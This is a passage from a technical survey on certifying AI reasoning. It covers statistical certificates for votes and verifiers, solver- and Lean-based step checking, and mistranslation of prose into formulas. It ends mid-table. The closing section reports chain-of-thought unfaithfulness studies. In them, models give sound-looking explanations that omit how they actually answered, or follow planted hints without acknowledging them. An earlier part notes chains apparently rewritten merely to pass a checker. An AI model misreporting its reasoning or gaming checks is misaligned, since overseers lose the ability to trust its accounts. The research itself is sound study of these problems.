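On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan allowed up to 100 samples per problem and set ε to 10%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters used 86.5 samples on average. Its vote was right on 36.8% of the problems, compared with 36.6% when it always used all 100. So stopping early cost nothing, but the vote was still wrong on almost two-thirds of the problems. (This includes problems where the rule ran out of samples without issuing a certificate, so the certified answers were probably right more often.)

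Vote margins carry some information about correctness, since they tended to be smaller on harder problems. But the guarantee is only that the vote matches the mode. The paper's statement that enough samples guarantee a "correct" vote could confuse readers, because "correct" there means matching the mode.

### When the most frequent answer is wrong

With two of the percentages swapped, the model answers 5 in half of its samples and 14, the correct answer, in 30%. A vote over 185 samples is then right at most 2.5% of the time, by a bound in Li and Long (2026), *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. Extra samples make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which raises accuracy if that answer is right and lowers it if it is wrong.

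The most common answer among a model's samples seems to be wrong fairly often. Li and Long drew nine samples per problem on MATH-500, and a wrong answer appeared more often than the right one on 28.4% of the problems with GPT-4.1-mini and on 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. A wrong answer appeared in at least six of the nine samples on 6.2% of the problems with GPT-4.1-mini and on 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B.

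The Martingale Majority Certificate's second bet succeeds only if the leader is more likely than all the answers below the runner-up combined. If the leader has 30%, the runner-up 10%, and hundreds of rare answers share the rest, the rule will hardly ever issue a certificate. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) compares a chosen answer only with its closest rival and separately bounds the probability of any answer not yet seen. In a simulation designed to resemble language-model answers, its rule issued a certificate in 93% of runs within 512 samples. The older rule did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples. With the newer rule, however, the user has to choose the answer to test before sampling. It also certifies only that the answer is the mode, which Ota and colleagues state is distinct from being correct.

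Both rules also assume independent samples. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) examines what happens when samples share something, such as their opening lines. If those lines miscopy 2/5 as 3/5, most continuations will arrive at 21/4, and the vote will receive a certificate. The certificate is valid for chains that begin with those lines, but it doesn't show what the model would usually answer if it started from scratch.

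A certificate for one problem is also poor evidence that a model is consistent in general. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The rule issued a certificate on 24% of the problems, even though the most common answer made up less than half of the samples on average across the whole set.

### Letting the vote abstain

To certify that answers are right, someone has to grade a sample of them. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 graded problems to decide when a vote is strong enough to report. The method samples 16 reasoning chains per problem and scores the quality of each, for example with a reward model (a model trained to rate responses). Chains with higher scores get more weight in the vote. For example, with only five chains, if three answer 5 with weight 0.2 each and two answer 14 with weight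 0.9 each, then 14 wins with 1.8 of the 2.4 total, or 75%. The system gives the winning answer if its share is above a threshold and otherwise abstains.

Conformal risk control sets the threshold. The loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right answer or abstains. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so the loss never increases, as the method requires. With 200 calibration problems and a 10% target, the system may give at most 19 wrong answers on those problems.

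On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got these results.

| Method | Share answered | Accuracy on answered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 82.3% |
| Weighted vote | 100% | 87.4% |
| Majority vote with abstention | 84% | 89.6% |
| Weighted vote with abstention | 95% | 90.1% |

The weighted vote gave wrong answers to 12.6% of the problems before abstention and 9.4% after. Reaching 9.4% by withholding answers at random would have meant withholding a quarter of them, so the vote share is a useful signal here. Abstention helps only if right answers tend to have higher vote shares than wrong ones, and on HotpotQA the difference was small. Weighting the votes helps less reliably. With Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, the weighted and unweighted votes with abstention both answered 96% of the problems, but the unweighted vote was slightly more accurate, at 91.4% against 90.7%.

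The 10% limit on wrong answers is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. That makes little difference when it answers 95% of them. But on the hardest MATH problems, Qwen3-8B answered only 55%. The system gave wrong answers to just over 9% of all the problems, but 17% of the answers it gave were wrong. Someone reading those answers would probably take the limit to mean that at most 10% of them were wrong.

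The guarantee also assumes that the user fixes the number of samples, the scores and the weights before looking at the calibration grades. When Li and Long tried several settings and reported the best one with an ordinary 5% error bar, the true error rate was above the bar in up to 22.5% of their random data splits. They derive a bound with a penalty for the number of settings tried. This bound held in every split, but it is loose. With 659 graded GSM8K problems, it certified an error rate of at most 10.9% for a vote that was wrong on 3.9% of new problems.

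### Accepting chains above a threshold

A reader who sees only the accepted answers needs a limit on the share that are wrong. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies certificates that provide this limit for single reasoning chains. A verifier scores each chain, and the system accepts those above a threshold. The certificate is a statement that at most a fraction α of accepted chains have wrong answers. The probability that the procedure issues a false certificate is at most δ over the choice of calibration set.

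| Source | What the guarantee limits | Graded answers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cordero-Encinar and Duncan | The chance of returning an answer other than the mode | No |
| Gu and colleagues | The share of all questions that get a wrong answer | Yes |
| Balaji | The share of accepted answers that are wrong | Yes |

Balaji's target can rise or fall as the threshold moves, so conformal risk control doesn't apply directly. The standard procedure uses the exact binomial bound instead:

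1. Sort the calibration chains by score and choose up to 20 possible sizes for the accepted set in advance.
2. For each size, count the wrong answers among the chains above the threshold and calculate the exact upper limit on the error rate, allowing a failure probability of δ/20.
3. Use the largest accepted set whose limit is at most α.
4. If no set qualifies, issue no certificate and accept nothing.

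The division by 20 shares the permitted failure probability among the 20 tests.

This procedure can't issue a certificate from a very small accepted set, even if every answer in it is correct. Under the exact binomial bound, such a set qualifies only if the number of accepted chains, a, is large enough that (1 − α)^a ≤ δ/20. With α and δ both at 10%, 0.9^a must be at most 0.005, which requires at least 51 chains. Balaji calls this minimum the certification floor. These are the floors for other targets, with δ still at 10%.

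| Permitted error rate | Floor with 20 candidate thresholds | Floor with one threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 11 |
| 10% | 51 | 22 |
| 5% | 104 | 45 |
| 1% | 528 | 230 |

The minimum of 51 accepted chains assumes that none of them has a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts a third of all chains, reaching that minimum requires about 153 graded problems. If 5% of the accepted chains have wrong answers, certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires about 195 accepted chains.

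Accurate models have this problem too, because a certificate is informative only if its target is below the model's error rate. Otherwise the system could accept every answer and still meet the target. One model in Balaji's study was wrong on about 9% of problems and had 74 problems for calibration. To certify even a 9% error rate, the verifier had to score 58 correct answers above the threshold and all of the roughly seven wrong ones below it.

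### How often an issued certificate is wrong

The δ in the guarantee limits false certificates as a share of all calibration sets, including those that produce no certificate. Suppose 1,000 teachers each collect their own calibration set, with δ at 10%. On average, up to 100 teachers may get a false certificate. That could be up to a fifth of the certificates if 500 teachers get one, or all of them if only 100 do.

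Balaji's proof is a single division. A certificate can be false only if the procedure issues one, so

P(false | issued) = P(false)/P(issued) ≤ δ/P(issued)

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. One procedure ignores the data, certifies every chain with probability δ, and otherwise abstains. For a model whose error rate is above α, this procedure satisfies the guarantee even though every certificate it issues is false.

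Balaji tested how often this matters using seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and about 37,000 graded chains in total. The models answered between 33% and 91% of GSM8K problems correctly, and each had 67 to 158 calibration problems. The test used five verifier signals. One used the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and another used the geometry of vectors computed from the written sentences. Two came from translating the model's internal states into words after each step. The fifth was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal states directly.

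The main comparison covers 21 pairs of model and signal, using three of the signals. When the target error rate was three-quarters of the model's own, the procedure issued a certificate for at most 10% of calibration sets in 15 of the 21 pairs. For those 15, the guarantee would hold even if every issued certificate were false. The system accepted only 5% of chains on average.

The probe did best. With the target set at the model's full error rate, it let the system accept two to three times as many chains as the signals whose features a person can inspect did. However, it gives the user no readable reason for accepting a chain.

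Real test sets were too small to show whether a particular certificate was false, so Balaji also ran a simulation in which the true error rate was known. The simulation drew 20,000 calibration sets for each of eight settings, four of which are shown here.

| Model's error rate | Target | Calibration problems | Verifier's AUROC | Certificate issued | Issued certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
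| 16% | 12% | 154 | 0.82 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 12% | 154 | 0.71 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 8% | 154 | 0.71 | 0.5% | 52% |
| 22% | 11% | 78 | 0.76 | 0.4% | 69% |

In every setting, the procedure issued a false certificate for at most 0.3% of all calibration sets, far below the permitted 10%. In the last row, an alarming 69% of the certificates issued were false, but the procedure rarely issued one. The false certificates also tended to miss by little. The typical one in that row had a true error rate of about 12% instead of 11%. The greater danger is that someone keeps collecting new calibration sets until one yields a certificate. In the last row's setting, this person would end up with a false certificate 69% of the time.

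### Testing the thresholds in order

Dividing δ by 20 makes each test harder to pass, and Balaji's improved procedure, FS-floor, avoids the division. It fixes the thresholds using the verifier's training data, then tests them on the calibration data in order from strictest to most lenient. Each test uses the full δ, and the procedure stops at the first failure. It can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first threshold whose true error rate is above α, which happens with probability at most δ.

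FS-floor starts its search at a threshold expected to accept between one and four times as many chains as the floor. A simulation run before calibration determines the multiple. Starting at the strictest threshold would fail immediately, because it accepts too few chains to reach the floor. Starting at a threshold that accepts exactly as many chains as the floor is also a poor choice, because a single wrong answer would end the search.

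FS-floor accepted more chains in all 21 pairs. With the target at three-quarters of the model's error rate, the average share accepted rose from 5% to 16%, and the share of calibration sets that produced a certificate rose from 10% to 28%. It does so partly by using more of the permitted failure probability. In the simulations, it issued false certificates for up to 5.5% of calibration sets, within the 10% limit. It also makes rare certificates more trustworthy. In the third row of the table above, it issued certificates for 12% of calibration sets instead of 0.5%, and about 18% of them were false instead of 52%.

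### Harder tasks and searching for high scores

Balaji then applied verifiers and thresholds from GSM8K to science questions, common-sense questions and logic puzzles. This breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies. In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, task and signal, the model's error rate on the task was above the certified target. The error rate among accepted chains exceeded the target in 40 of those 45 combinations and in none of the other 27.

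The verifier did little to lower the error rate on the new tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, with a target error rate of 22% from GSM8K, was wrong on 41% of the logic puzzles, and 40% of the chains that the probe accepted were wrong. Across all the combinations, the error rate among accepted chains was typically 94% of the rate for all chains on the new task. The figure on GSM8K was about 76%, which is also unimpressive. Balaji set the target for this test at the model's full GSM8K error rate, which let the system accept large sets. A stricter target might have shown a larger benefit from the verifier on both GSM8K and the new tasks.

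The second test concerns best-of-n selection, in which a system samples n chains for a problem and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Suppose the model gets a problem wrong every time, and each wrong chain has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold. With 32 samples, the chance that at least one passes rises to 48%. A threshold calibrated on single samples does not account for the extra samples.

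For Qwen3-4B with the probe, the error rate among accepted chains rose from about 9% with one sample to 15% with 32, against a target of 10%. With the word-probability signal, it rose from 8% to 11%. More samples don't always push the error rate above the target. For Qwen3.5-4B with the probe, it was about 11% with one sample, 14% with eight and 11% with 32, all below that model's 16% target. All of these rates come from the calibration sets that produced a certificate (between about 5% and 14% of them), so the exact values are uncertain.

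An overall failure count would have hidden the problem. The error rate exceeded the target for at most 5.6% of calibration sets, because most sets produced no certificate and so couldn't fail. Calibrating on chains chosen by the same best-of-n search restores the guarantee, but with 32 samples the system then accepted at most 0.5% of problems in three of the four main cases. Gu and colleagues avoid the mismatch by calibrating the whole vote over 16 chains and using the same vote on new problems.

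### What carries over to certificates for steps

The error limit is divided by the chance of issuing a certificate for steps as well, because the proof doesn't depend on what the labels measure. The same division applies to marginal guarantees like that of CROP, which may return an empty run of steps. If CROP has a 5% error limit and keeps at least one step in only a fifth of chains, up to a quarter of the non-empty runs could contain an error.

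The same minimum applies to any step-level certificate built this way, but it takes far more work to meet. At the rate Hard2Verify was annotated, checking every step of 51 accepted solutions would take about 130 hours, not counting the solutions that the verifier rejects. The same calculation applies to any small sample that experts label by hand.

The warnings about new tasks and best-of-n selection carry over too, because both break exchangeability whatever the labels are. CROP, for example, far exceeded its limit after the move from arithmetic to GSM8K. But the effect sizes Balaji measured don't carry over, and neither does the probe's advantage over the other signals, because all the verifiers in that study were trained to predict whether final answers were right. A probe trained this way counts the chain with two cancelling sign errors as a success, so judging steps with it would require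 retraining it on step labels and recalibrating the threshold.

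## Can logic solvers and proof checkers certify an explanation written in prose?

A program can check a reasoning step without expert labels if someone first writes the step as a formula. For example, it can use algebra to check whether x = 5 follows from 5x = 9x − 20, and the result doesn't depend on a calibration set or on what the next problem looks like. But most explanations are in prose, so a language model usually has to translate them into formulas first. Researchers call this translation formalisation, or autoformalisation when a model does it.

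### How a solver checks a step

Many systems check claims with Z3, a logic solver that also handles arithmetic. Z3 receives formulas for the premises and the claim, and searches for a case in which every premise is true and the claim is false. If no such case exists, the claim follows from the premises.

To check the last line of the x = 5 chain, the solver searches for a number that satisfies 5x = 9x − 20 but is not 5. There is none, so the line follows. The line before it infers 5x = 9x − 20 from x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. The solver finds that x = 21/4 satisfies the premise but makes the two sides of the claim 26.25 and 27.25, so this line is invalid. The reader can check this counterexample by hand.

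Contradictory premises can make this test worthless. The question gives the fraction as 2/5 and the faulty chain gives it as 3/5, and no x satisfies both. A solver given both equations as premises will never find a counterexample, so it will accept x = 1,000 as readily as x = 5. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) uses Z3 to check derivations that people wrote for logic problems, but first tests whether the premises can all be true together.

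Their results also show that checking a step depends heavily on collecting the right premises. Of the 1,305 steps they checked, 230 didn't follow from the premises the writer cited, but 191 of those did follow from the full set. In one case, the claim was that some German politician had sat in two particular parliaments. The writer cited the premise about the parliaments but forgot the premise that the man was a German politician.

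A weaker test checks only whether a claim contradicts what the program has already accepted. Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this test for logic puzzles in *SymStep* and point out that an invented claim passes if nothing contradicts it. Their best system solved 97% of 35 hard puzzles, but mainly because it also specified which unknown the model should work on next.

### Finding the unstated premises

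Explanations in law and medicine leave out many premises. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that tries to supply them. In the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. A source document grants these benefits to children who live with a parent and haven't yet turned 21.

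| Step in the chain | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
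| Charlie qualifies | None | Earlier steps are enough |

The second step becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The solver can't derive this from a birth year alone, because it also needs a premise relating ages to birth years. The added premise states that relation, and the limit of 18 comes from 2023 − 2005. The third step follows from the document's rule because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21.

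VeriCoT handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, adding new symbols if the existing ones aren't enough. If this keeps failing, the verdict is "untranslatable".
2. The solver checks whether the accepted formulas rule the step out. If they do, the verdict is "contradiction".
3. The solver checks whether the step follows from the accepted formulas. If it does, VeriCoT accepts it.
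4. Otherwise, the language model proposes premises from the question, the document or common sense, and VeriCoT drops any that conflict with what it has accepted. If the step still doesn't follow, the verdict is "ungrounded".

A chain passes if every step passes. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would find a contradiction if the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15". This is a mistake, because the added premise sets only an upper limit on Charlie's age. Charlie could be 15 or younger under that limit, so VeriCoT should label the step ungrounded. To find a contradiction, it would also need a premise that sets a lower limit.

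The solver doesn't check whether an added premise is true. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, a chain could pass because VeriCoT had added the premise that the sky is purple. They therefore use a language model to check whether the document supports the premises attributed to it and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable. On a set of tax-law questions, the model accepted 93.5% of the document premises and 83.9% of the common-sense ones. This part of the check is no more guaranteed than any other judgment by a language model.

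Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning chains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, produced for three datasets. ProofWriter contains small sets of artificial facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA covers US tax law. The accuracy given below for failed chains is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among failed chains | Chains that passed without added premises |
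|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 2.9% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 0.6% |

Almost no chains pass without added premises. But passing helps predict whether the final answer is right mainly on ProofWriter. On BioASQ, chains that failed had the right answer almost as often as chains that passed. The paper defines precision as the share of passed chains with the right final answer, so it doesn't measure how many of the passed chains were sound.

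After the model revised its reasoning chains using VeriCoT's verdicts, the pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy changed by only −1.7, +0.6 and +1.4 percentage points, respectively. The model seems to have mostly rewritten its explanations to pass the check, and a rewritten explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Proving each step in Lean

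Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing mathematics. A small core program called the kernel checks every inference. Lean can express far more mathematics than Z3, but a person or a model usually has to find the proof.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check ordinary chains of mathematical reasoning one step at a time. GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem stating that the step is correct. If the step rearranges an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one the conclusion. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs then tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem. Each step ends in one of four states: it needed no check, GPT-4o couldn't formalise it, Lean accepted a proof, or every proof attempt failed.

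The prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 statements taken from chains for 500 MATH problems. It may fail on a correct step because GPT-4o translated the step into a false statement, or because the statement is true but too hard to prove. Safe therefore doesn't reject a chain for one unproved step. A small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score, and Safe combines this with the score of a process reward model.

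Liu and colleagues used the combined score to pick the best of five solutions. With Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, 60.0% of the picks were right, compared with 58.1% for the best reward model alone and 59.6% for two ordinary reward models combined without proofs. The gain over such a combination was larger with DeepSeek-Math, at 52.4% against 50.1%. Safe needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model, so the proofs are an inefficient way to pick answers. Their advantage is that a reader can inspect the proof of an individual step, although the score for the whole chain has no guarantee.

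### Having the model write its own formulas

Safe has to guess the formula after the model has written its prose. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) instead trains the reasoning model to supply the formula. In this method, PRoSFI, the model writes each step in prose and adds a short structured record containing the step's identifier, the premises it uses (at most four), its conclusion as a formula, and the logical rule. A prover checks each record as a small separate problem, so the model doesn't have to write a proof.

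During training, an output receives a reward of 1 for a right answer if every step passes, 0.3 for a right answer if any step fails, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format.

Chen and colleagues also asked the same 7-billion-parameter model for full Lean proofs. Only 13.77% of outputs on the Hard test set and 4.35% on the Extra set received the full reward. The proofs that did compile usually consisted of one automatic command that had little to do with the prose. These results come from a small 2024 model, and much stronger models now write long Lean proofs.

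In the following results, "sound" means that the answer was right and a larger language model judged the reasoning valid.

| What training rewarded | Hard: right | Hard: sound | Extra: right | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Answers and full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| Answers and structured steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

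The structured steps made a large difference to soundness and little to accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that grading answers reveals little about steps. (Chen and colleagues write that asking for Lean proofs lowered both accuracy and soundness, but in their own table both rise on the Hard set.)

The test problems come from ProverQA, a synthetic logic benchmark, and the prompt gives the premises as formulas, so the model can't mistranslate the question. But the model can still write a formula that doesn't match the sentence beside it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas may leave out part of the prose, so a fully verified output could still contain unsound reasoning.

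PRoSFI gives one reward to the whole chain. A later paper, *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), rewards individual steps. A conclusion can serve as a premise only after the solver has accepted it, and a step earns credit for a right answer only if the answer depends on it. The first condition is a yes-or-no version of what ARES does with probabilities.

### A valid proof of the wrong formula

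A solver's verdict applies to the formulas it receives, and a wrong translation can make a bad step pass. Suppose Charlie's benefits document had a slightly different rule: a child qualifies *only if* they are under 21 and live with their parent. This gives two requirements, and there may be others, such as living in the right district. The correct formula is

Qualifies(x) → Under21(x) ∧ LivesWithParent(x)

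where → means "implies" and ∧ means "and". A translator that overlooks the word "only" writes the converse:

Under21(x) ∧ LivesWithParent(x) → Qualifies(x)

The chain still ends with "Therefore, Charlie qualifies." With the correct formula, Z3 finds a case in which Charlie is 18, lives with Bob and doesn't qualify, so the conclusion doesn't follow. With the converse, Z3 proves that he qualifies. That proof is valid, but it rests on the wrong formula, so Charlie may still be refused the benefits.

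A machine-checked proof certifies only that the conclusion's formula follows from the premises' formulas. The permitted failure rate for that property is zero. Because nothing is random, the proof needs neither a calibration set nor exchangeability. The guarantee assumes that the checking program works correctly and that the formulas mean the same as the prose. The second assumption is much less secure, and the proof provides no evidence for it.

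Running the formula doesn't provide much evidence that the translation is correct either. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies translations that run without errors and give the expected verdict but aren't equivalent to a reference formula. For example, if a problem asks for a number greater than 5 and the translation reverses the inequality to x < 5, the solver reports that a solution exists for either formula. Of the 950 model-written translations in the benchmark, 260 were wrong in this way. That share reflects how the benchmark was built, so it doesn't estimate how often models mistranslate in general.

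### How often translations fail

Ansari and Liza's audit comes closer to such an estimate. OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps, and Ansari and Liza picked 50 at random from the 1,075 that passed and compared the translations with the original sentences. They judged 46 translations faithful. Three others made a step stronger than the writer's claim, which does little harm by itself, because premises that support the stronger claim also support the weaker one. Only the remaining translation could have produced a misleading pass.

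The observed rate of one in 50 is low, but the true rate could be as high as 9% by the exact binomial bound. Even at 2% per step, a ten-step chain would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one misleading pass, if the mistakes were independent.

Mistranslation also causes false alarms. Of the 39 steps that didn't follow even from the full set of premises, 21 came from reasoning errors by the human writers, 11 from errors in o3-mini's translation, and seven from errors in the dataset's own formulas. Formulas from human annotators evidently need checking too. Ansari and Liza found 763 problems with a definite answer and formulas that a program could read, but in 354 of them the premises didn't support the published answer, so they excluded those 354 from the main test.

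Translation failures are most damaging on incorrect steps, since those are the steps a checker is supposed to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check students' proofs. Experts judged that it had handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully (2%), but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the system had corrected the student's error. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean rejects the statement, and an automatic loop revises it until Lean accepts it. This removes the student's mistake, although the loop's instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

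*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating reasoning steps, requires translations to be faithful to invalid steps as well as valid ones. This makes automatic repair risky in general. A compiler error may come from bad Lean code or bad mathematics, and a loop designed only to remove the error does not need to distinguish them.

An accurate translation can also change the verdict, because logics differ in what they count as false. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) used fixed rules to translate 187 questions from a logic benchmark into Lean. Lean confirmed 104 of the 105 true items (99.0%) but only 30 of the 82 false ones (36.6%). The benchmark counts a statement as false whenever the premises don't establish it, whereas confirming it as false in Lean requires a proof that it is false. In one group of questions, the researchers had removed a rule that the conclusion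 depended on, which left the conclusion impossible to prove or disprove, and Lean confirmed none of the 20 false items.

Both conventions are valid, but a checker has to use the one the writer had in mind. A clinician who concludes that a patient has no allergies because the chart lists none is using the benchmark's convention. Lean would accept that conclusion only with a further premise, such as "the chart lists every allergy."

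### Checking the translation

One remedy is to translate the same text several times and check whether the results agree. In Singh and colleagues' tests, agreement among five attempts separated correct translations from misleading ones fairly well (AUROC 0.863), while the solver's verdict alone did no better than chance. Repetition helps catch occasional errors, but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

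Given a trusted reference formula, a solver can check whether the translation is equivalent to it. The solver searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If it finds none, the two are equivalent. In the flipped-sign example, 3 satisfies x < 5 but not x > 5, so the check fails. A reference is rarely available, because anyone who had one wouldn't need the translation.

Singh and colleagues therefore used reference formulas to train a 27-billion-parameter model that judges new translations from the prose and the formula alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.961 on their benchmark, but only 0.642 on one dataset with a different style of logic. It also improved problem-solving less than one might expect from its benchmark AUROC. Accuracy was 65.5% with a single translation per problem, 74.8% with a vote over five, and 76.8% with the full system, including the trained checker.

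*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes a method for rules that have no reference formula. A model translates the rule into a formula, the formula back into prose, and that prose into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. This catches translations that change the meaning along the way, but it can miss a misreading that stays the same throughout. If the model first turns "only if" into "if", an accurate back-translation will contain "if", and the second formula will match the first. This may be why round-trip checking did poorly in Singh and colleagues' comparison, with an AUROC of 0.578 against 0.950 for their own method on the same set.

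For mathematical theorems, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) tests a formal statement with probes, which are related statements that should or shouldn't follow from the theorem. Using the results to guide translation cut the rate of formal statements that didn't match their source by 47%. In Charlie's case, a useful probe would be the statement that a child who meets both conditions qualifies even if they live in the wrong district. This follows from the mistranslated formula but not from the correct one.

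Human review remains necessary where errors matter, and systems can make it easier. VeriCoT lists each added premise and its source in prose, so a tax lawyer could check the premises without reading the formulas. The lawyer would still have to trust that the formulas match the premises. Reviewers may also disagree about what a text means. On disputed translations, Singh and colleagues' trained checker was good at predicting whether a translation was equivalent to the reference formula (AUROC 0.907). It was worse than an ordinary model judge at predicting how a panel of language models read the problem (0.679 against 0.778).

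### Mathematics compared with medicine and law

Machine-checked proof works best in mathematics because people have little to review. They check that the theorem's formal statement and the definitions it uses match what they meant to prove. Lean checks the proof, however long it is. The proof doesn't have to match anyone's prose argument, because any valid proof establishes the theorem.

Proof checkers can now certify AI-generated proofs of research problems. In November 2026, an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, as the news site The Quantum Insider reported that month in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Scott Aaronson, one of the computer scientists it is named after, wrote in his blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November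 2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. The certificate covers the theorem, while the experts' reading supports a prose explanation of why it holds.

Even in mathematics, the formal statement can differ from the intended one, because prose relies on unwritten conventions. For example, dividing by zero gives zero in Lean's standard mathematical library. The fraction x/(3x − 7) therefore equals zero at x = 7/3, although it is undefined in ordinary mathematics. But mathematicians can list such differences and check for them.

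Premises in law and medicine are usually defeasible, meaning that they normally hold but have exceptions. Suppose a premise is that patients with a certain infection should receive penicillin. If a translator writes this as a rule about all such patients, the solver will prove that a patient with a penicillin allergy should receive it too. Adding a second rule that allergic patients must not receive penicillin doesn't cancel the first. The two rules contradict each other for this patient, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The translator instead has to write every exception into the original rule. Clinical guidelines can supply many of these exceptions, but probably not all.

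Leaving such premises out doesn't solve the problem either. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares language models with solvers on legal texts and finds that solvers often return "neutral" where the models label an inference as valid. For example, one contract clause requires a party to return "any and all materials" on request. Most readers would take that to include confidential documents, but a solver needs a premise stating that confidential documents are materials. The models were more accurate because they assumed such premises without support in the text. The solvers' verdicts were stricter but less useful to someone who wants to know what the contract requires.

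Everyday inferences have the same difficulty. An entailment model might give a score of 0.85 to the claim that Sarah, stretching in her running shoes at sunset, is going for a run. A solver can prove that claim only with a premise such as "everyone who does this goes for a run", which is false. Vague terms cause a similar problem. Clinicians treat advanced age as a sign of sepsis risk, but a formula needs an exact cutoff. If the translator picks 65, the solver will treat patients aged 64 and 65 differently, although the clinicians' criterion makes no such distinction.

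## Does a sound explanation show how the model reached its answer?

None of the step-level certificates described so far can distinguish a model that worked out x = 14 from one that recalled the answer and filled in the algebra afterwards. Someone who only wants to know x can ignore the difference, but it matters for predicting how the model will handle the next exercise or finding out whether it used evidence it shouldn't have.

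### Sound but unfaithful, and faithful but unsound

Models sometimes give valid explanations that misdescribe how they reached their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds numbers such as 36 and 59. Some of its internal features performed a calculation, while others acted like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is sound and gives 95, but the description leaves out the lookup.

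An explanation that contains a mistake can still show how the model reached its answer. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98 and added 7, reaching 105 instead of the correct 147. When the researchers switched off one internal feature associated with multiplication, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to reach 147. The final answer changed along with the faulty step, so the bad arithmetic seems to be a fair account of how the model reached 105.

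Many researchers overlook the difference between a sound explanation and one that shows how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on reasoning chains, and 21.7% had a central claim that would fail if the chains were unfaithful. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 had such a claim.

### Planting a hint

In the classic demonstration, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts and reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that the models often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for the wrong option.

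Later studies turned this into a standard test. A researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, and keeps the cases where the model switches to that option. The score is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with a text hint, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate varied by hint and by model. Across models, it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

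| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
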